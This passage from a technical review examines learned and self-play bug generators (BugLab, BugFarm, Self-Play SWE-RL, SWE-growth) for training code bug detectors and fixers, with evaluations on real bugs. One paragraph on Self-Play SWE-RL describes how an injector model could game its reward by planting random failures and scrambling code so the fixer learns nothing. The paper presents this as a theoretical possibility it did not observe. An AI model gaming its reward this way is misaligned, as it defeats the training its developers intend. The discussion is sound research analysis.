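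The separate processes make it easy to compare the learned selector with random injection. The developers replace the learned selector with one that draws uniformly and keep the rest of the system the same. Differences between the resulting detectors on natural bugs should then come from the choice of faults. In both cases, at most about five in six of the detector's examples contain a planted fault, since BugLab adds one untouched function for every five rewrites. This is still far above the rate of bugs in real code.

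### Testing the selector against a fixed detector

The detector's accuracy on the selector's bugs is a poor measure of whether the selector is learning, because both models change during training. If accuracy stays at 62% for a week, it may be that neither model has improved or that both have improved at the same rate. If accuracy rises, the detector may have got better or the selector may have got worse.

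Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe the same difficulty with simulated predator and prey robots, whose scores depend on opponents that are also evolving. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, find the loss curves of generative adversarial networks largely uninformative because each model can undo the other's progress. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains one model to propose tasks and another to solve them, and attributes dips in the solver's success rate to harder tasks rather than a worse solver. The dips alone could not establish that, but the jointly trained system also scored higher on outside tests than versions in which only one model learned.

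Allamanis and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the detector fixed. They saved a copy of the selector after half a day of training and every 24 hours after that, and generated 10,000 buggy samples with each copy. They then tested all the samples on one detector that had already finished training in a separate run, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the faults. In the table, repair accuracy is the share of faults for which the detector picks the right repair when given the fault's location.

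| Selector's training time | Location correct | Repair correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 83.8% | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| 1.5 days | 80.7% | 72.9% | 62.5% |
| 2.5 days | 83.0% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| 3.5 days | 82.5% | 69.8% | 61.7% |
| 4.5 days | 83.0% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| 5.5 days | 83.0% | 68.6% | 61.1% |
| 6.5 days | 78.7% | 72.4% | 60.5% |

The selector learns to make modestly harder faults. Over six days, the fixed detector's joint accuracy, the share of faults it fully solves, falls from 64.2% to 60.5%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points between two samples of this size, and the decline is fairly steady. Allamanis and colleagues report similar trends for other models but give no figures.

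The selector had probably learned more than this before the first measurement. The same type of detector has a joint accuracy of 70.3% on randomly planted faults, in a test set where about a tenth of the functions are untouched. After 12 hours, joint accuracy on the selector's faults was already about six points lower. The comparison is rough because the functions differ, but it suggests that much of the learning happened in those 12 hours.

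With the untouched functions excluded, the detector's location accuracy on random faults works out at 83.8%, the same as on the selector's faults at half a day. Five days later, its accuracy on the selector's faults was still 83.0%. For most of the run, then, the selector's faults were barely harder to locate than random ones, and almost all their extra difficulty was in the repair. In the last day, location accuracy fell by 4.3 points and repair accuracy rose by 3.8. Allamanis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faults that are hard to locate and faults that are hard to fix.

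Adding the two losses together creates this trade-off, which is a drawback when training a detector because developers mainly need to know whether there is a bug and where it is. A selector trained only on the location part of the loss might suit that purpose better, though it might also give the detector less practice at working out what the code should have done.

The final selector's faults are harder to repair partly because 23.8% of them are argument swaps, compared with 8.4% of random faults. Argument swaps are the hardest kind to repair. Even when given the location, the detector picks the right swap in only 57.3% of random cases. A call with four arguments has six possible swaps, so the location alone doesn't determine the repair. The change in the mix of bug kinds would by itself have lowered repair accuracy from about 84% to about 80%. Accuracy was actually 72.4%, so the selector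 had probably also learned to pick harder faults within each kind.

Using a detector from a separate run makes the test more convincing because the selector could not have learned that detector's quirks. At least some of the difficulty must therefore carry over between detectors, though the bugs may well have been harder for the detector the selector was training against. But testing against a single fixed opponent gives a limited view. Simione and Nolfi point out that populations can improve against one set of opponents while getting worse against others, and that evolving populations often cycle through old strategies. They describe tests against opponents from earlier and later stages of training.

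*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* tests each model against a frozen version of the other, although it trains a bug fixer rather than a detector, and its generator aims for bugs of middling difficulty. As the generator trained, a frozen fixer repaired fewer of its bugs, and as the fixer trained, it repaired more bugs from a frozen generator. Grnarova and colleagues propose a more demanding test, which freezes each model in turn and trains a new opponent to do as well as possible against it.

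Half of that test could be run on BugLab without a new opponent. Each function has about 130 possible rewrites, so a program could try them all against the fixed detector and measure how often the selector's top choice is the hardest for the detector. Doing this for 10,000 functions would take about 1.3 million altered copies, less than twice the size of the random test set that Allamanis and colleagues had already built. They did not report such a comparison, so it isn't clear how close the selector comes to the worst case it was designed to approximate.

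## Generators that write their own faults: validity and difficulty

BugLab's selector can't make bugs that need a new method call or an extra condition, the main gap that Stein and colleagues found in fixed lists of edits. A language model can write these bugs. If asked to break `can_board`, it might insert `seats = max(seats, 1)` above the correct comparison. The function would then give a wrong answer only for a bus with no seats and no passengers. Swapping an operator or a variable could not have produced that fault.

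A model that writes freely can also produce unusable examples. The same model might return `passengers + 1 <= seats`, which looks different from the original but gives the same answer for all whole numbers, so labelling it faulty would be wrong. Or it might delete so much code that a fixer cannot work out what was there. Developers therefore have to check that each example contains a fault and that the model they are training can learn from it.

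### Hard bugs from an untrained generator

Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, made hard bugs without training a generator. Their system, BugFarm, uses the attention weights of the kind of model that developers turn into bug detectors. These weights roughly indicate how much each piece of code contributes to the model's representation of the whole. BugFarm finds the 10% of statements with the least attention and prompts a general language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to write up to three bugs by changing only those statements. It discards any result that doesn't parse, or whose changed statements are no longer among the least attended. The detector's representation of the buggy version should then be close to its representation of the original.

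BugFarm's bugs were harder to detect and repair than those of two older tools, LEAM and μBERT. One detector trained on LEAM's bugs missed 58.5% of BugFarm's and 41.7% of μBERT's. A fixer repaired 28–29% of BugFarm's bugs, 36% of LEAM's and 49% of μBERT's. Ibrahimzada and colleagues also tested detectors trained on real bugs. The reported figures imply that half the test code was faulty, and accuracy was between 49% and 58%, little better than guessing, whichever tool made the bugs. This makes those results harder to interpret.

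Ibrahimzada and colleagues advise against training on BugFarm's output. They argue that a model gains nothing from buggy examples that it represents almost the same way as correct code, and that training on them may make it worse on unfamiliar cases. Their results show that BugFarm makes hard bugs quickly, at about nine seconds per function, but they didn't test whether training on these bugs helps or hurts.

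### When the hardest example has the wrong label

BugLab's rules let the selector change `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` and label the result as a bug. The two expressions always give the same result, because Python's `find` method returns the position of one string inside another, or -1 if it isn't there, and never anything lower. A detector that correctly reports no bug is therefore marked wrong.

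A detector that reports no fault gets a high loss, which trains the selector to make more changes of this kind. The detector can lower its loss by learning to report `<= -1`, but then it reports correct code. Allamanis and colleagues saw this on real packages, where their detector often suggested replacing `<= -1` with `== -1` and also suggested swapping two variables that referred to the same object. They attribute such warnings to the selector's harmless "bugs", though they didn't count how many of these it had planted.

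Wrong labels can be much more common among the hardest examples than among planted faults as a whole. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of the changes used in mutation testing are equivalent, meaning that they don't alter what the program does. Suppose the figure is 5%, and a detector misses 10% of real faults and reports nothing for 90% of equivalent changes. Out of 1,000 planted changes, it will miss 95 real faults and report nothing for 45 equivalent changes, so about a third of its apparent misses will have the wrong label. If the detector improves until it misses only 1% of real faults, that share rises to 83%. A generator that selects for misses would then collect mostly labelling errors. Random injection also produces equivalent changes, but they stay at 5% of its examples because it doesn't select for misses.

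### What running the tests can establish

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so developers usually rely on the program's own tests. After making a change, they rerun the tests that passed on the original code and accept the change as a fault if at least one fails. This check rejects every equivalent change, provided that the tests give the same result every time. BugLab would have rejected the `find` example if it had used this check.

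The check is slow. Ibrahimzada and colleagues used about 60,000 processor-core hours to check 1.9 million changes from the three tools. At that rate, checking the roughly 12 million planted faults that BugLab needed would take nearly 400,000 hours. The check is also limited because tests cover only some functions.

A change that passes every test may still be a fault. Ibrahimzada and colleagues sampled 300 of about 265,000 changes that had compiled and passed the tests. They asked 97 people to judge the sample, with three people looking at each change, and 143 of the 300 were judged to be bugs by majority vote. The work took 290 hours, or nearly an hour per change, so hand labelling is too slow to replace tests.

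Kiele and colleagues found an even higher proportion among bugs designed to evade tests. They gave language models short programming problems, each with a correct solution and a few tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They then ran the buggy programs on a much larger hidden set of tests. On one of their two problem sets, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a bug that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one in 88% of cases. This fell to 12% when the model couldn't see the tests.

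Across both problem sets, 65 of this model's changes also passed the hidden tests. One of the researchers inspected them and judged 49 to be real bugs, 9 equivalent to the original, and 7 ambiguous. One ambiguous case was a function for merging three dictionaries, where the task didn't specify how to handle duplicate keys. Tests can't settle a case like that until someone decides what the program should do.

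Discarding every generated example that passes the tests therefore loses many good ones, and probably the more realistic ones, since natural bugs in released code have usually passed the existing tests. One solution is to confirm each bug with a test and then remove that test from the code the model sees, as Self-Play SWE-RL does for its fixer.

For security flaws, *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate demonstration instead. Its generator writes a change to a real application and is rewarded only if the application still builds and passes its ordinary tests, and an automated check shows that the flaw can be exploited. Compared with this check on 600 changes, a judgement made without running the code wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that couldn't be exploited and missed 4.6% of those that could.

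Their system trains a detector, unlike the fixer systems below, so it also needs correct examples. On some tasks the generator has to write a harmless change of similar size, and it gets a higher reward when the detector is inclined to call the change dangerous. This directly targets false alarms, which BugLab's selector does only when it happens to choose NoBug. "Harmless" has a narrow meaning here, because each automated check looks for only one kind of flaw.

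### Faults that are too hard to learn from

A generator can pass all these checks and still produce useless exercises. If its reward is just the share of failed attempts, it gets the highest reward for exercises that the fixer can never solve. For example, it could delete a table of prices that appears nowhere else in the project. Restoring the table would repair the program, but the fixer has no way to work out the prices.

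Such tasks are a particular problem for group-relative reinforcement learning, a common way to train fixers. The fixer makes several attempts at the same bug, and each attempt $i$ gets a score $r_i$ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Training then compares each score with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's scores, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt gets about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With four zeros, every score equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the fixer learns nothing from the scores. The same happens with four ones, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations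 of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $g$ attempts in a group have the same result with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$. The table gives this probability for groups of four and eight.

| Chance of success per attempt | No signal from 4 attempts | No signal from 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
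| 25% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

Uniform groups are common. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that about 90% of groups failed completely at the start of one training run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful attempt and a model's performance. A weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. *Selective Rollout* (2026) says that some training methods drop uniform groups after the attempts, while others try to predict them beforehand. Either way, the work of generating those bugs is wasted.

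BugLab's detector doesn't have this problem, because it learns from labels. If it assigns almost no probability to the right answer, the label produces a large correction. A model that learns only from its own successes needs to succeed sometimes. The argument for bugs of moderate difficulty is therefore much stronger for fixers and for detectors trained by reinforcement learning than for detectors like BugLab's. For those, the main danger of very hard examples is wrong labels.

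Generators can also lose their training signal. If four detectors all miss two different faults, counting the misses gives both faults the same score, and the generator can't learn which was better hidden. Pahwa and colleagues avoid such ties by scoring each fault by how confident the detectors were.

### A reward for difficulty in Self-Play SWE-RL

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds difficulty into the generator's reward. The system trains a language model with 32 billion parameters to fix bugs, and the same model plants them under different instructions. As the injector, the model explores a software project, works out how to run the tests, and submits two patches. The first plants a bug, and the second deletes or weakens the tests that would expose it. As the fixer, the model gets the buggy project with the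 weakened tests, and the second patch in reverse, which shows what the repaired code must do. It gets no English description of the bug.

Before the fixer sees a bug, the system runs a series of consistency checks:

- The injector's test script must work on the original project, with enough tests passing.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
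- Weakening the tests must make some of the failing ones pass again.
- Undoing the change in any single file must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

When scoring a repair, the system also restores the original tests, so the fixer can't succeed by editing them.

The fixer typically makes eight attempts at each bug. If $s$ is the share that succeed, the injector's reward is

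$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a consistency check fails} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

The injector's reward is 0.775 if the fixer succeeds in one of eight attempts, 0.1 if it succeeds in four, and −0.8 if it never succeeds. The injector therefore does best with a bug that the fixer repairs exactly once, but it can't control the number of successes that precisely. If the fixer has a 1% chance of repairing a bug, all eight attempts will usually fail and the injector will receive the penalty.

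Averaging over the possible results gives the expected reward for a valid bug with a true success rate of $p$:

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big]$$

This is −0.68 at a success rate of 1% and 0.09 at 50%. It peaks at 0.37, when the success rate is about 26% (Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 20%). The size of the penalty doesn't affect where the peak falls, but with four attempts it would move to 37%. According to an analysis in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the fixer learns most from bugs it fixes 50% of the time, so the injector's reward is highest for bugs that are somewhat harder than ideal. At 26%, the scores still have about three quarters of their maximum variance.

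The more elaborate reward helped little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector only for passing the consistency checks, the fixer did almost as well. They suggest that the injector learns too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. They also think bugs that are too easy or too hard waste effort but do little harm.

The instructions for writing bugs seem to have mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the injector for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the fixer improved least. Telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with bugs made by reversing old changes from the project's history worked best. The difficulty reward was presumably used in all three versions. If so, it wasn't enough to prevent the trivial edits.

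The drawback of removing code is that real bugs seldom consist of missing code. Wei and colleagues therefore added "higher-order" bugs. When the fixer fails, the system uses the code containing the failed repair as a new exercise. Part of the fault is then a mistake that a model made while trying to write working code, much like the accidental bugs that BugPilot collects from agents adding features. The code still contains the original planted bug, so these faults are only partly natural. The system stops at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

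During training, the fixer's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than a fixer trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

Wei and colleagues also explain how a capable enough injector could earn the maximum reward while the fixer learned nothing. It could make the program fail at random, at the rate that earns the most reward, and scramble the rest of the code so that the fixer couldn't find the cause. A less extreme strategy is to keep planting one kind of bug and make it gradually more obscure. They present both strategies as theoretical possibilities and do not report seeing either. Still, they advise basing the bugs on varied real projects and stopping training well before the injector finds its best strategy.

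### Using a teacher to find learnable bugs

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many self-play exercises give a fixer any training signal. They planted bugs in tasks from four programming languages and gave the fixer four attempts at each. Every attempt failed in 47 of the 63 groups, and every attempt succeeded in 3. Only the other 13 groups, which had both successes and failures, could provide a signal for group-relative training.

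They then gave the 47 failed tasks to the teacher, a stronger model that does not change during training. It solved 17 of them at least once in four attempts, and 9 at least twice. Those 17 bugs were clearly repairable. The test doesn't show whether the other 30 were impossible or just too hard for both models.

More attempts by the student would have solved only a few of the failed tasks. In a separate test, going from four attempts to eight reduced the share of tasks with no success from 34.9% to 32.1%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the share would have fallen to about 12%. The student therefore had almost no chance of solving most of the tasks it failed.

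SWE-growth, which also trains a fixer, uses the teacher in two steps. If the student fails every attempt at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, the student learns by imitating the teacher's repairs. The student then tries the selected tasks again, and those it solves only some of the time go into group-relative training if the teacher still does better than the student. The injector earns a reward when its bug is valid and qualifies for either step, and loses up to one point for a broken submission.

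Liang and colleagues started from 101 real issues and ran an initial round and then two more. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Pro issues that each fixer resolved.

| Fixer | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% |
| Self-play without the teacher | 29.1% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs added | 29.9% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% |

Adding only the teacher's repairs to self-play gained 0.8 points over self-play alone. The rest of the system, mainly its way of choosing tasks and rewarding the injector, gained another 1.8 points. These gains are small, given that scores for the same fixer varied by a little over one point between evaluations. The reported spread comes from three evaluations rather than from repeated training. There was also very little training. The imitation step in the first full round used 36 recorded decisions, and the reinforcement step used nine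 groups with mixed results.

The self-play baseline is Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-Play SWE-RL. It gained only 1.4 points, whereas Wei and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.8 on the same benchmark. The starting models were different, and Wei and colleagues trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, while the SWE-growth models generated roughly 100 million in total. The comparison with this baseline therefore suggests that a teacher helps when training is limited, but it provides less evidence about large-scale self-play.

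Training the injector made many of its bugs easier, whereas BugLab's selector learned to make harder ones. The student solved 8.7% of the untrained injector's bugs in all four attempts, and 24.0% of the trained injector's. The teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The student solved ten bugs in some attempts but not others before the injector was trained, and nine after. The teacher outperformed the student on six of those ten and on all nine. With so few cases it is hard to be sure, but the injector seems to have learned mainly to write bugs that the teacher could repair reliably.

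## Whether learned bug selection helps detectors find real bugs

Allamanis and colleagues tested learned selection fairly directly in BugLab. They trained the same networks with and without the learned selector, then tested them on bugs that programmers had made by accident. The selector helped the detectors find somewhat more of these bugs, but it also made them flag more correct code as buggy. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks that are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between training methods matter more here than the scores.

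### Collecting the real bugs

The real bugs form a test set called PyPIBugs. A program searched the commit histories of Python packages for changes that exactly matched one of BugLab's rewrites, ignoring formatting and comments. The rewrite also had to be the only code change in its file. The search found about 9,000 candidates.

One of the researchers then read each change and its commit message, and rejected it if it didn't look like a bug fix. Many of the rejected changes adjusted a setting, such as a default value, a version number or how much a program prints. The researcher kept 2,377 of the 9,000 changes, but the software couldn't parse three of them. More than half of the remaining 2,374 are variable misuses.

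Allamanis and colleagues also kept the corrected version of each function. A good detector should report a bug in the original but not in the corrected version, which usually differs by a single symbol.

### Four ways of training

The experiment compared four sources of training faults:

- **Fixed random faults:** a set of one million functions with randomly planted bugs, made once and reused.
- **Fresh random faults:** new random bugs throughout training, made by the same system that serves the learned selector.
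- **Learned selector:** new bugs chosen by the selector as it trains alongside the detector.
- **Learned selector with augmentation:** the same, plus harmless rewrites such as renamed variables.

The table gives joint accuracy, the share of answers that get both the location and the repair right. For the untouched functions in the random test set, the right answer is "no bug".

| Training faults | Graph network, random bugs | Graph network, real bugs | GREAT, random bugs | GREAT, real bugs |
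|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random | 62.4% | 20.0% | 51.0% | 16.8% |
| Fresh random | 69.4% | 21.2% | 63.9% | 20.6% |
| Learned selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned selector with augmentation | 70.3% | 26.4% | 65.3% | 23.2% |

Learned bug selection helped the detectors mainly on real bugs, so testing only on random bugs would have missed most of its benefit. Switching from random to learned selection added 3.0 points on real bugs and 0.2 on random ones for the graph network, and 3.4 and 0.1 points for GREAT. In contrast, switching the graph network from fixed to fresh random faults added only 1.2 points on real bugs and 7.0 on random ones.

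The abstract of the BugLab paper reports an improvement of "up to 30%" on real bugs. This seems to refer to the graph network's rise from 20.0% to 26.4%, which is 32% in relative terms. The lower figure comes from training on the fixed random set. Fresh examples then added 1.2 points, learned selection 3.0 and augmentation 2.2. Learned selection by itself therefore gave a relative improvement of 14%, or about 71 more bugs out of 2,374.

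A gap of 3.0 points is slightly larger than chance variation in the test bugs would usually produce. Training runs also vary, and Allamanis and colleagues report only one result for each setting. Augmentation helped one network on real bugs and slightly hurt the other, so differences of about a point probably mean little. The best reason to think the selector's effect is real is that both networks gained by similar amounts.

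Most of the gain was in locating bugs. The graph network's location accuracy on real bugs rose from 27.0% to 31.3%, and GREAT's rose from 26.8% to 32.8%. Repair accuracy, measured with the location given, rose by only 1.5 and 0.7 points respectively. This is a little surprising, because the selector's bugs had mostly been harder to repair than random ones, but barely harder to locate for much of its training.

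### More reports on correct code

Every function in PyPIBugs contains a bug, so a detector can score higher just by answering "no bug" less often. Results on the corrected functions show that this happened. In the next table, the area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a detector ranks its reports. It averages precision over all thresholds for reporting a bug, on real bugs and corrected functions together. A report counts as right only if both the location and the repair are right. A perfect detector would score 1.

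| Training faults | Graph network, corrected code recognised | Graph network, area | GREAT, corrected code recognised | GREAT, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random | 17.8% | 0.087 | 20.7% | 0.044 |
| Fresh random | 47.5% | 0.108 | 52.5% | 0.117 |
| Learned selector | 32.9% | 0.160 | 28.6% | 0.140 |
| Learned selector with augmentation | 32.6% | 0.187 | 48.2% | 0.129 |

The graph network wrongly reported 67.1% of the corrected functions as buggy when trained with the learned selector, compared with 52.5% when trained on fresh random faults. But the area under the curve also rose, from 0.108 to 0.160. Lowering the detector's threshold wouldn't have raised the area by itself, so training with the selector probably did help the detector recognize real bugs.

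The extra false alarms may be avoidable. With augmentation, GREAT recognised 48.2% of the corrected functions, close to the figure for random selection, and still solved more of the real bugs. The graph network did not improve in the same way. With one run per setting, it's hard to tell whether augmentation made the difference or whether how readily a detector reports bugs varies a lot between runs.

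Allamanis and colleagues then ran their best detector on the 4,000 most downloaded Python packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings, of which 19 were real bugs. They reported 11 of these to the developers, who had accepted six of the fixes by the time of publication. Of the other eight, three were already fixed or in abandoned projects, and five were too minor to report. One accepted fix was in a project called moto. The code looked up an object called `identity_pool`, found nothing, and then raised an error about `identity_pool` instead of `identity_pool_id`, so the error message didn't identify the missing item.

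A precision of 1.9% is far too low for everyday use. Allamanis and colleagues didn't similarly inspect a detector trained on random faults, so the low precision can't be attributed to learned selection in particular. Most of the false alarms concerned literals, such as default settings. The odd-looking warnings differed from one trained detector to another, so they tried averaging five graph networks. This raised location accuracy on real bugs only from 33.5% to 34.4%.

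### What the mix of bug kinds explains

The gain may occur because the selector's bugs resemble real ones more closely than random bugs do. The next table compares how common each kind of bug is in the three sources. Its last two columns show how often the graph network, trained with the selector and augmentation, finds the right location.

| Kind of bug | Share of real bugs | Share of random bugs | Share of selector's bugs | Located, random | Located, real |
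|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 53.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 17.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 83.9% | 33.7% |
| Argument swapping | 11.9% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 85.0% | 33.2% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 8.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 71.8% | 27.6% |
| Wrong literal | 3.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% | 71.7% | 21.6% |
| Wrong binary operator | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 83.0% | 27.2% |
| Wrong assignment | 1.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 20.0% |

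The selector is closer to reality than random injection when measured by the largest frequency ratio, which the earlier bound used. That ratio is about 2.3 for the selector (for comparison operators) and 3.7 for random injection (for Boolean operators).

Overall, however, the selector's mix of bug kinds is further from programmers' mix than random injection's is. About 24% of the selector's bugs would have to change kind to match programmers' mix, compared with about 19% of randomly injected bugs (each figure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes). The selector's figure is higher mainly because it makes twice as many argument swaps as programmers do. The selector's mix was measured at the end of one training run, whereas the detector also learned from the selector's earlier choices. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector's bugs are hard to find but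 not necessarily realistic.

The mix of kinds of bug explains little of why real bugs are much harder to find. The graph network locates 83.8% of random bugs and 33.5% of real ones. If the random bugs had the same mix of kinds as the real ones, it would locate 83.3% of them. The mix therefore accounts for about half a point of the 50-point gap, and the rest comes from differences within each kind.

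The gap is widest for assignment operators, where the detector locates 96.1% of random bugs but only 20.0% of real ones. Most assignments in Python use a plain `=`, so a random change usually replaces it with a rarer operator, such as `+=`, that looks out of place. A programmer who forgets the `+` in `+=` leaves an ordinary `=`, which is much harder to spot.

Allamanis and colleagues suggest that the selector helps by avoiding bugs that are easy to detect. Later work on type checkers, which look for operations that make no sense for a given kind of value, provides some support for this. In *The Power of Types*, Chen, Hernández López and colleagues (2024) ran a type checker on several collections of variable misuses. It caught 15–20% of the randomly planted bugs but only 5% of the real ones. Most of the bugs it caught were trivial, such as using a variable before the program had defined it.

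Chen and colleagues then removed these easy bugs from the training data. The resulting detectors found more of the remaining bugs, both planted and real, but their precision fell. BugLab's selector had a similar effect, though it can't have worked in quite the same way, because BugLab's rules already exclude most undefined variables. Random injection could still produce many other easy bugs for the selector to avoid.

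Developers can also aim for realistic bugs. *DeepMutants* (2021) describes a generator that hides a symbol and uses a language model to replace it with a plausible alternative. The generator is trained to predict real code, not to fool the detector. In one real Java bug, a programmer wrote the variable `p1` instead of `p2`. A random replacement would recreate that mistake less than 15% of the time, whereas a model that uses the surrounding code can identify `p1` as the only other variable of the right type. *Learning Realistic Mutations* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2022) reports that bugs sampled from a language model resembled real bugs more closely than standard mutations did in three programming languages, and trained better detectors. Training on hard bugs or realistic bugs can therefore work better than training on random ones, but neither result shows which of the two is better.

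### Retesting at realistic base rates

Allamanis and colleagues also tested their best detector on a balanced set of 1,278 real variable misuses and 1,278 untouched functions. Its precision was 74% and its recall 84%, which implies that it flagged about 30% of the untouched functions as buggy. With one faulty function for every 183 correct ones, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.5%.

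A test set that He and colleagues built from project histories contains 336 real variable misuses and 61,539 functions assumed to be correct. They trained one graph network on randomly planted bugs and another on bugs chosen by BugLab's selector. The second network had higher recall (50.6% versus 36.3%) but slightly lower precision (1.16% versus 1.31%).

These figures give the false-positive rates. A recall of 36.3% means that the first detector reported 122 of the 336 faulty functions. If those were 1.31% of its reports, it made about 9,313 reports in all, of which 9,191 were false:

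$$\frac{122/0.0131 - 122}{61{,}539} \approx 15\%$$

The same calculation gives about 24% for the detector trained on BugLab's bugs. It reported 48 more of the faulty functions but also raised roughly 5,300 more false alarms. The next table gives the counts and false-positive rates, calculated the same way, for all three kinds of bug that He and colleagues tested.

| Kind of bug | Training faults | Faulty functions reported | Reported with the right location | False-positive rate | Precision |
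|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | Random | 122 of 336 | 53 | 15% | 1.3% |
| Variable misuse | BugLab | 170 of 336 | 52 | 24% | 1.2% |
| Wrong operator | Random | 209 of 491 | 179 | 9% | 5.6% |
| Wrong operator | BugLab | 273 of 491 | 183 | 21% | 3.1% |
| Argument swapping | Random | 123 of 246 | 84 | 25% | 1.0% |
| Argument swapping | BugLab | 127 of 246 | 79 | 32% | 0.8% |

The improvement in recall almost disappears when the detector must also locate the bug. For variable misuse, the detector trained on BugLab's bugs reported 170 faulty functions, 48 more than the other detector, but pointed to the actual mistake in only 52, one fewer than the other. This suggests that BugLab's bugs mainly made the detector more likely to report a bug.

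Allamanis and colleagues had found a gain of more than four points in location accuracy, so the two tests gave conflicting results. The retest is a weaker comparison. Its random bugs came from a fixed set while its selected bugs kept changing, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with selection. Training on random bugs was also stopped at the point where the detector did best on a separate set of real bugs.

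He and colleagues ran BugLab on a much smaller scale. They used 80 rounds of 5,000 examples and trained on each round 40 times, whereas the original system made at least 15 million examples and used each at most four times. They also left out augmentation. A longer run might have reproduced the original gain, but it would be less likely to fix the false alarms, because the full-scale version also flagged most of the corrected functions as buggy in its own test.

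### A second phase with real bugs

He et al. propose training the detector in two phases. The first uses equal numbers of correct functions and functions with planted bugs. The second uses real bugs and many more correct functions, with 626 bugs and 118,888 correct functions for variable misuse, and 872 bugs and 73,015 correct functions for wrong operators.

With so many correct functions, easy cases could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore use a focal loss in both phases, which reduces the weight of examples that the detector already handles well. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the right answer, the loss is

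$$L = -(1-p)^2 \ln p.$$

This is a quarter of the ordinary loss at $p = 0.5$ and one ten-thousandth of it at $p = 0.99$. The refinement mattered much less than the data. Without it, precision on variable misuse was 64.2% instead of 64.8%.

The next table shows the effect of the second phase. The last row for each kind of bug gives the results for the full method, which used randomly planted bugs in the first phase and started from CuBERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of code.

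| Kind of bug | Network | First-phase bugs | Real bugs reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | Graph network | Random | 4 of 336 | 3 |
| Variable misuse | Graph network | BugLab | 2 of 336 | 1 |
| Variable misuse | CuBERT | Random | 46 of 336 | 25 |
| Wrong operator | Graph network | Random | 58 of 491 | 72 |
| Wrong operator | Graph network | BugLab | 158 of 491 | 147 |
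| Wrong operator | CuBERT | Random | 216 of 491 | 197 |
| Argument swapping | Graph network | Random | 10 of 246 | 2 |
| Argument swapping | Graph network | BugLab | 9 of 246 | 2 |
| Argument swapping | CuBERT | Random | 14 of 246 | 5 |

The operator results are the best evidence for learned selection at a realistic base rate. After both training phases, the graph network that started on BugLab's bugs found 158 of the 491 real bugs, compared with 58 for the one that started on random bugs. Its precision was also higher (52% against 45%). Before the second phase, the detector trained on BugLab's bugs had looked worse, with a precision of only 3%. It seems to have already learned something useful, which its many false alarms obscured. The caveat about fixed and changing data still applies.

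For variable misuse, the same procedure left the detector reporting almost nothing. It made three reports on the whole test set, two of them correct, so its precision was 67% but it missed 334 of the 336 bugs. With one faulty function for every 183 correct ones, a detector can justify a bug probability above 50% only if a function has some feature at least 183 times as common in faulty functions as in correct ones. The graph network apparently found almost no such features. A lower threshold would catch more bugs but bring back some of the false alarms.

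Starting from CuBERT helped more than changing the planted bugs. A CuBERT detector trained on random bugs in the first phase beat the graph network trained on BugLab's bugs, for both operator bugs and variable misuse. He et al. didn't report a CuBERT detector trained on BugLab's bugs and then on real ones, so it isn't clear whether combining the two changes would improve detection further.

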